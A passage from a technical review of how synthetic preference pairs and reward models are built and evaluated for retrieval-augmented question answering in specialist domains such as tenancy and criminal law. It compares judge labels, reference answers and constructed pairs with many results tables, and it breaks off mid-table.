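Performance rises quickly with the number of pairs. The average of the four models beats most of the general reward models after 500 pairs, beats every earlier model after 1,000, and peaks at 4,000. If a tenth of the pairs in each smaller set had unanswerable questions, as in the full set, 500 pairs would include only about 50 in which abstaining is the preferred response.

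These numbers weaken the case for doing without experts. At ten minutes a pair, a lawyer could label 1,000 pairs in about 170 hours, or a month of work, while 35,000 pairs would take three years. The 1,000-pair estimate somewhat understates the labelling needed, because Coman and colleagues picked their pairs from a far larger pool of labelled answers, and legal questions may need more pairs than web searches do.

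They also trained the four models without the context. Scores fell to between 52.3% and 56.9% on ContextualJudgeBench, about the level of the general reward models, and to between 7.2% and 25.2% on unanswerable questions. An abstention wins when the question is unanswerable, but it should fail the eligibility check when the question has an answer. Without the context, a model can't tell these cases apart, and although the training data still included unanswerable questions, they were only a tenth of the total.

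On Coman and colleagues' own 500 test pairs, where DeepSeek-V3's labels and the pair rule determine which answer is preferred, models trained with the context scored between 77.4% and 83.4%, and models trained without it scored between 51.4% and 55.2%. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the context, because Coman and colleagues also dropped the factuality label from the pair rule for the models trained without it.

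The same 4,000 pairs can train a judge model that names the better answer in text. On ContextualJudgeBench, where a judge model guessing at random would score 25%, this training raised Qwen-2.5 14B's score from 37.3% to 53.9% and Mistral-Nemo's from 22.3% to 50.0%. o1 scored slightly higher, at 55.3%.

### The same reward models on different labels

Two general reward models appear in both papers, which makes it possible to compare the labels themselves. All figures are pairwise accuracy in percent.

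| Test pairs | Source of the labels | InternLM-2 7B | Skywork 8B | Models trained on RAG pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | o3-mini's comparisons | 75.1 | 68.7 | 84.3 |
| Coman and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3's labels and the pair rule | 46.6 | 52.8 | 77.4–83.4 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | Human ratings and construction | 50.1 | 59.4 | 70.0–75.2 |

The last column shows results for the reward model of Zhang and colleagues in the first row and the four models of Coman and colleagues in the other two. The top two rows are similar in that column, but the general models' results differ between them. Without special training on RAG, InternLM-2 agrees with o3-mini on three quarters of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, but it does no better than chance on Coman and colleagues' pairs.

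The most likely reason is that o3-mini's overall verdicts favor much the same qualities as ordinary preference data, such as a thorough, well-written answer from a strong model. Coman and colleagues removed many of those cues by balancing which models wrote the answers and making every choice depend on relevance, support or abstention. Their reward models did worse than the general ones on another test set, RAG-RewardBench, so the advantage depends on which qualities a test rewards. Developers can easily check newly made pairs by running an existing reward model on them. If it already scores well, the pairs probably teach little about reading the context.

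### What a reference answer adds

Only one of the three prompts used by Coman and colleagues, the eligibility prompt, includes a reference answer. A judge model without one has to recall or derive the right answer itself, and how much this matters depends on how hard the question is.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well judge models agree with human analysts on answers to 200 questions. They wrote 160 business and finance questions with experts and took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test set. Six models answered every question. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response as correct or incorrect, and judge models then did the same. The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the analysts. The scores appear to be corrected for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

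| Judge model and questions | No reference | The judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.48 across all the questions, but it did badly when grading the ones it could not answer. Using its own answer as a reference helped little on those questions because that answer was wrong. A human-written reference fixed most of the problem, and Qwen 2.5 7B with good references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with model-written references. However, the analysts saw the same references, so some of the improvement comes from the judge and the analysts relying on the same material.

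Reference answers written by a model need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 had written for the existing test set were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. The judge models in the study all date from 2024, and current ones would get more of the questions right, but the problem should persist wherever the judge's own knowledge is limited.

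A judge in RAG already has the retrieved context, so it doesn't depend on memory alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares the effects of giving a judge the source text and giving it a reference answer, using 500 pairs. A judge with neither had a balanced accuracy, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, of 0.645. The score was 0.852 with the source text and 0.919 with only the reference answer. Adding the reference to the source text raised the score by 0.051. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference and the judge only has to spot the match.

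Few legal answers match a reference closely. On 310 summaries, which could acceptably be written in many ways, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it was given a reference. The evidence is weak, because the increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring the judge's output but not another. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

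*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives firmer evidence of the same problem. When judges used reference answers to grade 624 answers to open-ended questions, they wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that a reference-based dataset marks as wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

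Such mistakes matter more in a training set than in a test. Suppose the reference answer gives the notice period only as "60 days" because its writer was thinking of a new tenant. A judge might mark "60 days, or 90 after two years" as departing from the reference. Under Coman and colleagues' pair rule, an answer with a failing eligibility label can only be the rejected one, so the reward model would learn to prefer the incomplete answer.

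A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on how the prompt tells it to use the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open-weight judge models on five sets of human-labeled pairs, mostly using references written by GPT-4o. With a basic prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human labels on 72.3% of pairs. With two existing prompts that include a reference but give little guidance on how to use it, agreement was 74.0% and 74.8%. It was 79.1% with a prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and prefer the answer closer to it.

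Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already at 85.2%, gained less than a point. The best prompt tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which would be risky for specialist RAG. In the tenancy example, the judge would penalize the 90-day period.

### What the judge still does when there is a reference

If every question has a trusted reference answer, a developer could skip the judge and have a program compare each answer with the reference. For school mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found this the most precise of the checks it measured. A program could also check the "no" in the juror question, but it could not determine whether the reason given is sound or whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

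Shi and colleagues tested how much it helps to have a judge model read the answers. They had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 general prompts, for about $40, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on them. The tuned model then wrote five answers to each prompt, and they paired the best with the worst for further training with DPO. They tried several ways of picking the best and worst answers, all using the same references. The scores below are on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

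| Source of the preference labels | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned on the references only) | 53.9 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4 |
| Similarity of meaning by embeddings (BERTScore) | 58.8 |
| The tuned model as judge, without the reference | 67.5 |
| The tuned model as judge, with the reference | 73.1 |

The judge without a reference did better than either automatic comparison with one, so on these prompts its own assessment of the answers was more useful than the reference. The judge did best when it also had the reference. A model also evaluates the answers in this test, and it may favour qualities that judge models tend to rate highly. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o evaluates the answers, the ranking was the same, but the gaps between the judge and the automatic comparisons were smaller. None of the prompts included retrieved passages.

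In RAG, the judge must also check that the context supports the answer. An answer may match the reference and still include an unsupported claim, so Coman and colleagues check every sentence against the passages in a separate step. For the questions they relabelled as unanswerable, a model might reproduce the right answer from its training and match the reference exactly, but the pair rule would still reject it because the context lacks the evidence.

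An expert can also contribute to more labels by writing references than by comparing pairs of answers. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to create each finance question with its answer, while labelling one pair is assumed to take ten minutes. But a reference helps to label every answer to its question, and fifteen answers can form 105 pairs. A lawyer who spends an hour writing one careful reference therefore contributes to far more labels than one who spends it comparing six pairs, though any gap in the reference carries over into all of those labels.

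## Pairs whose order is fixed by how they are made

A judge model can be wrong about which of two answers is better. Developers can avoid using one by constructing the answers, or the contexts they go with, so that the order is known in advance. Coman and colleagues do this for abstention, where a missing document determines which response is preferred. Other methods do it for every pair. Each method assumes something about the procedure, for example that a context no longer contains the answer or that an edit made an answer worse. A pair gets the wrong label when that assumption fails.

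### Swapping contexts and answers

*Prompt Generate Train (PGT)* (Krishna, 2023) proposes a way to adapt a small RAG system to a private document collection with very few human labels. GPT-4 and a smaller model write questions and answers from its passages. For each question, the system retrieves the best-matching chunks and removes those the answer came from. A model then explains why the remaining chunks cannot answer the question.

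P is the context with the evidence, P′ is the context without it, A is the answer, and N is the "cannot answer" reply. The reward model gives a score s to each of the four pairings of a context with a response. Krishna lists four orderings to train on, but the loss function printed below the list uses a slightly different four.

| Ordering | In the list | In the loss | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
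| s(P, A) > s(P′, A) | Yes | Yes | Yes, P supports A and P′ does not |
| s(P′, N) > s(P′, A) | Yes | Yes | Yes, P′ lacks the evidence |
| s(P, A) > s(P, N) | No | Yes | Yes, P has the evidence |
| s(P, A) > s(P′, N) | Yes | No | No, both responses are right |
| s(P′, N) > s(P, A) | Yes | Yes | No, both responses are right |

The ordering s(P, A) > s(P′, A) compares the same answer A in two contexts, P and P′, unlike an ordinary preference pair, so a model can satisfy it only by using the context. It also helps put scores for different contexts on a common scale, which ordinary pairs cannot do.

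The last two rows contradict each other. The loss uses the one that ranks a justified abstention above a supported answer. Krishna may have meant s(P′, N) > s(P, N), which would be justified and would complete the pattern. The printed loss still favours the right response within each context. But it pushes good answers below good abstentions, so a developer who discards responses below a fixed score would lose the good answers first.

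All of this assumes that P′ lacks the answer, but Krishna removes only the chunks used to write A. If a leaflet elsewhere in the collection repeats section 12 of the Tenancies Act, P′ may still contain the notice period, and the pair then trains the reward model to prefer a needless abstention. Krishna's filter has a model answer each question again from freshly retrieved chunks and drops the question if the two answers disagree. This checks A but not P′. The proposal includes no experiments, so it gives no measured comparison with judge labels.

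### Removing the evidence, or burying it

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on 1,000 questions, using matched contexts of five passages each. Some contexts contain the evidence. In another, the retriever ranked all five passages highly but none contains the answer, so the model should abstain instead of answering.

A string search found the expected answer in every context that was supposed to contain it. It is less reliable for showing that an answer is absent, since a search for "60 days" misses a passage that says "sixty days". The contexts with evidence would also need changes before they could train a reward model, because each question has only one or two passages with the answer and copies of them fill the remaining slots. A reward model could learn to favour answers whenever passages repeat.

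The study also includes a misleading context, in which one passage replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and it counts abstention as the only correct response. Suppose someone alters section 12 to say 45 days. The answer "45 days" is faithful to the context, and nothing there shows that it is false. A reward model would need information about the real law to learn to reject it. For a developer who treats the context as the gold standard, the label is backwards because "45 days" is the better response.

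Removing more text makes the label more reliable but the pair easier to judge. Franzone and colleagues remove everything on the passage's topic, so the answer is unlikely to remain, but the context that is left is visibly about something else. Zhang, Peng and colleagues remove only the key fact, so a model has to look for that fact, but one careless edit can leave it in.

Adding irrelevant text should not change which of two answers is better, and Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this in *LongRM* to label answers to very long contexts. Some judge models do poorly on such contexts. For example, Llama-3.3-70B picked the better answer in 74.9% of pairs at about 4,000 tokens but 36.5% at 128,000. Tang and colleagues therefore have weaker models answer from the long context, then have a stronger model evaluate the answers using only the decisive chunks and a reference answer. Afterwards they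 put the discarded chunks back. The labels still come from a judge model, but the judging is easier. The verdict can be wrong for the full context if a discarded chunk mattered. For example, a claim about registered post looks unsupported if the judge sees only section 12, but a later section on serving notices might support it.

Training on this data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 45.5% to 60.9%, averaged over six context lengths. The better answer was determined by automatic comparison with reference answers. Chance is 50%, and Tang and colleagues attribute many of the low starting scores to verdicts in the wrong format, so part of the gain comes from better formatting. Scoring models, which can't produce a misformatted verdict, gained about two points. These gains are relative to models not trained on this data, so they don't show how much better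 the labels are than those from a judge given the full context.

### Writing the second answer to fit the label

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the label before the second answer is written. A language model answers the question, the program picks "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second answer to fit that label. For questions with retrieved passages, the prompt for a worse answer describes relevance, faithfulness and completeness, and tells the model to choose a few of these to do worse on. The order is only as reliable as the model's ability to follow that instruction. Shen and colleagues argue that models are better at this than at judging answers on several criteria at once.

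They tested the idea on QA Feedback, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages and human-labelled answers. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, either judged pairs or wrote them. The table shows the percentage agreement with the human labels for three small reward models. RLCD is an earlier method that prompts for one good answer and one bad one.

| Training pairs | Gemini-Nano-1 | Gemini-Nano-2 | PaLM 2-XXS |
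|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 63.7 | 67.6 | 70.3 |
| Judge labels | 56.3 | 59.4 | 57.8 |
| RLCD | 60.2 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| RMBoost | 61.3 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Human and judge labels | 61.3 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Human labels and RMBoost | 68.0 | 68.4 | 75.0 |

RMBoost beats judge labels by one to six points, and RLCD gets most of that gain with a simpler prompt. In the bottom two rows, adding judge-labelled pairs to the human ones made all three reward models worse, while adding RMBoost pairs made all three better.

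The exact gaps are uncertain. Most of the published accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from 256 test pairs rather than the full 1,272. With 256 pairs, the margin of error is about six points. The direction is fairly consistent, though, and a fourth model, Gemma 2B, also did better with RMBoost than with judge labels.

A model told to make an answer worse may improve it instead. Suppose the first answer gives both notice periods and adds the unsupported claim about registered post. A model told to make it less complete might drop that claim, and the "worse" answer would then be the better one. Shen and colleagues had a judge check the finished pairs, and it disagreed with the planned order on about a quarter of them, compared with less than 5% for RLCD. Yet keeping the disputed pairs lowered Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy by only about half a point when the training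 data also included human labels. Accuracy should have fallen further if most of those pairs had been in the wrong order, so many were probably near-ties or mistakes by the judge.

Shen and colleagues also tried using existing reference answers as the chosen ones and generating only the worse ones. With these pairs, Gemini-Nano-1 reached 68.8%, slightly higher than with the usual method. This variant would suit a law firm with a file of vetted answers, since a lawyer has already approved the chosen answer in every pair. Generating the QA Feedback pairs with GPT-4 cost about $41 at April 2024 prices.

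### Giving one writer a disadvantage

Before RMBoost, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues wrote a construction rule for each quality they wanted in a long answer, in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). Several rules pair two ChatGPT answers to the same question, one written from better material than the other, such as relevant passages instead of irrelevant ones, or search results instead of memory. Another rule has a model break a good answer into claims, corrupt each claim believably and put the answer back together. The simplest rule takes the rejected answer from a different but related question.

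They then had people, and separately GPT-4, choose the better answer in each pair. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each set of choices matched the rule.

| Expected better answer | Expected worse answer | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from relevant passages | Written from irrelevant passages | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| ChatGPT's answer from memory | Answer to a related question | 85.5 | 93.5 |
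| Two top forum answers, merged | The top forum answer | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Written from search results | Believable corruption | 74.5 | 93.2 |
| The top forum answer | Believable corruption | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| Written from search results | Written from memory | 57.4 | 71.2 |

Search results barely helped because ChatGPT could already answer these questions, which came from the forum network Stack Exchange, without them. A rule that depends on the model lacking the needed information therefore becomes less reliable as models learn more. It should work better for a law firm's private files.

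Rosset and colleagues removed every type of pair on which people agreed with the rule less than 70% of the time. That makes sense for answers written from memory, but less so for corrupted ones, because the corruption is meant to be believable and a rater who doesn't check the facts may well miss it. GPT-4 agreed with the rule much more often than people did, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from the raters. A reward model for law needs the pairs that fool a lay reader, so this check only works if the raters know the field.

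The gains came mostly on tests that resembled the rules used to make the training pairs. On Stack Exchange, the reward model had to rank a question's own answers above answers to related questions. Training on user votes alone gave a score of 31.2, on a scale where 100 means a good answer always came first. Adding related-question pairs raised the score to 64.3, and adding all the other rules brought it to 64.6. On the human comparisons from WebGPT, the same small model scored 51.1% with votes alone and 58.1% with every rule, while picking the longer answer scored 56.7%. These tests don't include a reward model trained on judge labels for the same questions.

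### One passage, eight pairs

This example reuses the tenancy question, with the original section 12 as the context. The good answer is "60 days' written notice, or 90 days after two years", and the abstention is "The passages do not give the notice period." The table applies each method that produces text to section 12, and its last column gives the least that a reward model must learn to order the pair.

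| Construction | Chosen | Rejected | Enough to order the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a related question | Good answer | "The landlord may raise the rent once a year." | The question |
| Answer from memory | Good answer | "It varies, but 30 days is common." | A dislike of hedging |
| Clumsy corruption | Good answer | "The landlord may evict the tenant without notice." | General knowledge |
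| Believable corruption | Good answer | "90 days' written notice, or 60 days after two years." | Section 12 |
| Less complete second answer | Good answer | "60 days' written notice." | A preference for length |
| Section 12 present | Good answer | Abstention | A preference for answering |
| Section 12 removed | Abstention | Good answer | The context, or at least its topic |
| Section 12 altered to say 45 days | Abstention | "45 days' written notice." | Knowledge of the real Act |

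A reward model learns almost nothing about using evidence from the first three pairs. Once it has learned to spot answers to the wrong question, it might score the good answer 5 points above the one about rent. The gradient for that pair is then one minus the sigmoid of 5, or 0.007. A believable corruption with a gap of 0.2 has a gradient of 0.45, 67 times as large. Easy pairs cost as much to generate as believable ones but quickly stop affecting the model.

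A rejected answer that is incomplete teaches the reward model about completeness only if other pairs keep length from predicting which answer is preferred. In RMBoost's pairs for QA Feedback, the preferred answer is usually longer. Franzone and colleagues had a more extreme case in their legal pairs, and they replaced rejected answers such as "No." with terse but incomplete ones.

The pair with section 12 and the pair without it work best together, because a model needs the context to order both correctly. The pair without section 12 is harder if the remaining passages include, say, a section on how much notice a tenant must give. If only sections on rent remained, the model could order that pair correctly just by matching topics.

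Developers can screen for easy pairs by hiding the context. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should apply what it remembers about a user, gives a model the request and four possible replies but hides the user's preference. It drops the item if the model picks the reply that follows the preference in more than one of three tries. For pairs of answers, a model that can't see the context should score close to chance across the whole dataset. If it scores much lower, the reward model can learn to pick whichever answer looks less appealing.

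### Pairs without any text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that generates new embeddings instead of new text. It starts from 1,000 labeled pairs. Llama-3.1-8B turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network called a variational autoencoder compresses the embedding to a few numbers (16 in the experiments), adds random noise and expands the result into a new embedding. The new embedding gets the same label as the original, and a small reward model trains on both the old and new embeddings.

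The order survives if the original gap was large enough. In simplified form, Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

new gap ≥ original gap − c₁ × σ × √d − c₂ × ε

where the gap is the difference in score under the best possible reward model of this kind, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, ε is the error from compressing and expanding, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the two subtracted terms come to 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0.8 keeps its order, while a pair with a gap of 0.2 may flip. The guarantee is therefore weakest for near-ties. Nobody can read a new pair to check it, either.

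Tao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, then scored the picks with a Skywork reward model. On dialogue prompts, with eight times the original data, LENS averaged 2.20. Generating new text and labelling it with a reward model averaged 1.93 and took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.4 for LENS. On summaries of Reddit posts, LENS scored 1.48 and the other method 1.23. No people judged these picks, and neither test involved retrieved passages. LENS also has a setting that pushes chosen and rejected embeddings apart. Performance fell when it was too high, and Tao and colleagues suspect that this made the pairs too easy.

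### Cleaner labels, less realistic mistakes

Shen and colleagues describe the cost of construction with a weight for each training example:

β = probability of the example in the synthetic data / its probability in real data with human labels

Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on real pairs with each one counted β times, so β should be close to 1. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time, and a judge flips one label in ten. The label "B is better" then appears 14% of the time instead of 5%, so its β is 2.8. Constructed pairs instead distort how often each answer appears. If a model prompted to corrupt the good answer swaps the 60 and 90 days once in 50 attempts, and a real system does so once in 5,000 answers, β is 100. The reward model is then trained too much on that mistake and too little on the mistakes real systems make.

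Shen and colleagues estimate that RMBoost's typical β is closer to 1 than RLCD's. But their formula assumes that the planned label is right. When the "worse" answer is actually better, people would almost never give the planned label, and β becomes very large, as it does for a judge's mistakes.

Constructed questions can be unrealistic too. Each question in *DeclineCraft* (2026) opens with a scenario describing a player's situation. Ten models correctly abstained on 57.4% of the unanswerable questions without the scenarios and 50.9% with them, and every model did worse with them. Retrieval often returns passages that are relevant to the scenario but don't answer the question. The same could happen when a tenant describes a whole dispute before asking about notice.

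In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained only on synthetic pairs generally did worse than those trained on human labels. Mixing the two improved performance when synthetic pairs made up roughly 30% to 50% of the data. Performance fell in a pilot on QA Feedback that used seven synthetic pairs for every human-labelled one.

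## What training on one domain adds

A reward model can be specific to a domain, such as tenancy law, in three ways. The training contexts may be domain documents, such as sections of statutes instead of web pages. The labels may apply domain standards, for instance that an answer about notice must give both notice periods and cite the section. Or the reward model may have domain knowledge that the passages don't supply, for example that courts count the 60 days from the day the tenant receives the letter.

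Developers build synthetic preference pairs from domain documents, so training on the pairs always exposes the reward model to those documents. The model learns the domain's standards only if the labels apply them, and it learns domain knowledge only if some pairs can't be ordered without it. The fullest test in law is LegalRewardBench, a set of pairs that Franzone and colleagues built. In most of its pairs, the correct preference depends on whether to answer or abstain, a decision that isn't specific to law.

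### 1,220 pairs from 100 legal questions

Franzone and colleagues gave each of Butler and Butler's 100 questions six contexts of ten passages from the Criminal Charge Book. Three contain the passage with the answer and nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors, all from other topics. In each group, one set of distractors is random, one comes from BM25 keyword search, and one comes from the embedding model Nomic. Four open-weight models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered every question in every context, for a total of 2,400 answers.

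A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, first sorted the answers into attempts, abstentions and unusable text. It then checked the attempts for faithfulness to the context, and for correctness and completeness against the expert-written reference answer. These criteria decided each comparison in a strict order. Appropriate abstention came first, followed by faithfulness, correctness and completeness only where the context contained the evidence. Pairing the four answers within each context gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 had a winner.

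| What decided the pair | All pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt beat a needless abstention | 610 | 91 |
| An abstention beat an unsupported attempt | 347 | 47 |
| Faithfulness | 169 | 12 |
| Correctness | 56 | 4 |
| Completeness | 38 | 2 |

Abstention determined which answer was preferred in 78% of the pairs, while correctness, the criterion added for law, did so in fewer than 5%. When three other judge models relabelled the answers, the same answer was preferred in 91.7% of the pairs and the preference reversed in 1.2%, but no lawyer checked any of the pairs.

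The legal documents do make the abstention pairs harder. Given ten random passages from the manual, the four models correctly abstained 95.0% of the time. The rate fell to 74.0% when BM25 picked the passages for relevance and to 73.8% when Nomic did. A specialist manual contains many passages on closely related points of law, and these lead models to answer when they shouldn't.

### General pairs against legal pairs

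Franzone and colleagues split the pairs by question, so no question appears in both training and test. They trained models with DPO on the 940 legal training pairs, on 1,600 general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, or on both. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on the 280 legal validation and test pairs combined, where chance is 50%. The labels come from GPT-OSS-120B and are combined by the order of criteria.

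| Training pairs | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| General | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Legal | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| General and legal | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Legal, length-balanced | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| General and legal, length-balanced | 84.9 | 81.4 |

In the first four rows, general pairs help more than legal ones, and adding legal pairs to the general ones doesn't help. Franzone and colleagues conclude that grounding and abstention are partly general skills. That seems plausible, but there were more general pairs than legal ones. For Ministral-8B, the 95% intervals also overlap (61% to 72% with general pairs and 55% to 66% with legal pairs).

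Exposure to legal text explains little of the gain in the bottom row. When Franzone and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral-8B only on the chosen answers from the same mixed data, its accuracy on the 156 test pairs rose from 56.4% to 58.3%. DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, raised it to 91.7%.

### The length artefact

In the original legal pairs, abstentions are much shorter than attempts to answer. A needless abstention averages 11 tokens, and the attempt preferred over it averages 94. A justified abstention averages 12 tokens, and the rejected attempt averages 104.

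Summed log-probabilities therefore favour the abstention in both cases. Suppose a model gives each token of the 94-token answer a probability of 0.8 and each token of the 11-token abstention a probability of 0.3. The sums are −21.0 for the answer and −13.2 for the abstention, so the abstention scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. The averages per token are −0.22 and −1.20, so averaging favours the answer.

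Averaging corrects the scores on the legal test, but DPO's training loss still sums token log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, raising every token's log-probability by 0.1 adds 0.94 to the implicit reward of the long answer and 0.11 to that of the abstention. Most of the adjustment therefore goes to the long answer regardless of its content, which probably makes it harder for the model to learn from the content.

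To balance the lengths, Franzone and colleagues had an untrained copy of Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter answer in pairs of uneven length. It expanded chosen abstentions into two or three sentences on why the context is insufficient. For rejected abstentions, they prompted it to ignore the context and answer confidently from general legal knowledge instead of refusing.

Franzone and colleagues say this keeps the underlying failure, but where the rejected response was an abstention, it replaces one failure with another. The original pairs trained the reward model to prefer an answer over a needless abstention, while the rewritten pairs train it to prefer an answer based on the passages over one from memory. These pairs make up half of the total and 91 of the 156 in the test set.

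After the rewriting, abstentions appear almost only as chosen answers, so a reward model could favour every abstention, justified or not, with almost no penalty. The general pairs guard against this because they include needless refusals. On ContextualJudgeBench, whose labels come from human ratings and from the way the benchmark was constructed, Ministral-8B trained on the mixed data scored 93.0% on answerable questions and 78.0% on unanswerable ones, up from 74.4% and 30.0%. Franzone and colleagues give no such figures for the model trained on the balanced legal pairs alone, and I would want to see them before using that model.

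The test pairs went through the same rewriting, with the same prompts and model. The balanced pairs therefore trained a reward model on the comparison the test uses, while the original legal pairs trained it on one that the test mostly no longer contains. The reward models may also recognise the rewritten answers by their style, because the prompt forbids citing the context and the chosen answers often mention it. Testing the trained models with the context hidden would show how much they rely on such cues.

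Length balancing added 19 points on the legal test but did not help on ContextualJudgeBench, whose pairs were not rewritten. Ministral-8B scored 73.7% on ContextualJudgeBench after training on general pairs and the original legal pairs, and averaged 72.0% over three runs when the balanced legal pairs replaced the originals. This suggests that the match between training and test data matters a lot.

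Some of the rewritten pairs may also have the wrong label. A model that answers the juror question from general legal knowledge could easily say, correctly, that the judge doesn't have to excuse the juror. Franzone and colleagues don't describe relabelling the answers after rewriting them.

### How much 156 pairs can show

The 156 test pairs come from only about ten questions, so they may not be independent. A reward model that handles one question badly may get a dozen pairs wrong together. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 49% to 64% for the untrained Ministral-8B and from 86% to 95% for the trained one, a difference too large for chance to explain. If results on pairs from the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the 156 pairs would give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin of error would roughly double.

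The published results show some sign of this. If both figures come from the same run, 91.7% accuracy on the test pairs and about 85% on all 280 pairs imply about 77% on the 124 validation pairs. A gap of 15 points between two groups of ten questions is more than independent errors would normally produce. The questions may differ a lot in difficulty. The validation pairs may also have kept their short abstentions, since the list of computing costs mentions rewriting only the training and test pairs.

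Ten questions are enough to show that training had a large effect on this test, but too few to rank methods that differ by three points, such as those in the bottom two rows for Ministral-8B. The six test pairs on correctness and completeness provide almost no evidence about either criterion.

### From Victorian criminal law to American law

Franzone and colleagues also tested the trained models on two sets of questions about US law. One has 500 yes-or-no questions on state housing law, each with the relevant part of the statute. The other has 117 multiple-choice bar exam questions, each with a passage of case law, and the reward model has to prefer the right answer to a randomly chosen wrong one. The labels for both sets come from their answer keys.

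| Model | Housing, before | Housing, after | Bar exam, before | Bar exam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2 | 70.4 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 61.5 |

Ministral-8B gained 16.2 points on housing and 4.3 on the bar exam. The bar exam gain amounts to five questions, and the intervals largely overlap (47% to 65% before training and 52% to 69% after). The two Qwen models gained little on either test.

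Before training, Ministral-8B answered yes to nearly every housing question. It was right on every question whose answer is yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer is no. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2% respectively. These rates don't fit the overall accuracies in the table, which are 54.2% before training and 70.4% after. A mix of yes and no questions that gives 70.4% after training would give only about 28% before it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, doesn't depend on the mix. It rose from 50.2% to 67.4%, so there does seem to be a real gain of about 17 points.

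Franzone and colleagues suggest that grounding transfers between jurisdictions more readily than legal reasoning does. Answering a housing question requires judging whether a statute supports a conclusion, while a bar question also requires applying the law to complicated facts. The results for Ministral-8B fit this explanation, but I think the explanation goes further than the evidence. Correctness decided the preference in only 49 of the 940 legal training pairs, so the model had little legal reasoning to transfer. Two of the three models also hardly improved, which is odd if grounding transfers readily.

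It is also unclear how much the Victorian pairs contributed to the model's results on the housing questions. Franzone and colleagues describe the training data as mainly Victorian criminal law, but 1,600 of the 2,540 pairs were general. A model trained on the general pairs alone might have done as well, and they don't report testing one.

### Do the documents need to come from the field?

In *Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)*, Doan, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate about 6,500 questions and answers from defence documents, each linked to its evidence. They trained an answering model, Llama-3.1-8B, on this data, but did not train a reward model. Compared with Llama without this training, task success improved by up to 26% and the hallucination rate fell by 47%.

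In the revised version, *A Benchmark Construction and Evaluation Framework for Specialist Domains* (2026), Claude Sonnet generated the training data and GPT-4o generated the 1,259 test items, from separate sets of documents. This addresses the objection that the model may just have learned the patterns of a generator that produced both. Hallucination still fell by more than half. Defence experts assessed the generated questions and the reliability of the judge model's scores, and the evaluation also included questions written entirely by people.

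Neither version compares training on defence data with training on the same kind of data from ordinary documents, so the gains could come from practice at answering from passages, whatever their subject.

Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for medicine in *Genie*. They had a language model write one set of questions and answers from research papers in PubMed, a medical database, and another from Wikipedia passages. They then trained the same small answering model, Flan-xl, on each set separately and tested it on medical questions with the relevant text supplied. They ran the comparison once with each of two generating models, Falcon-40B and Llama-2-70B.

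| Training data | Similarity to reference (BERTScore) | Words taken from the context | Support according to an entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 60.6 | 38.2 |
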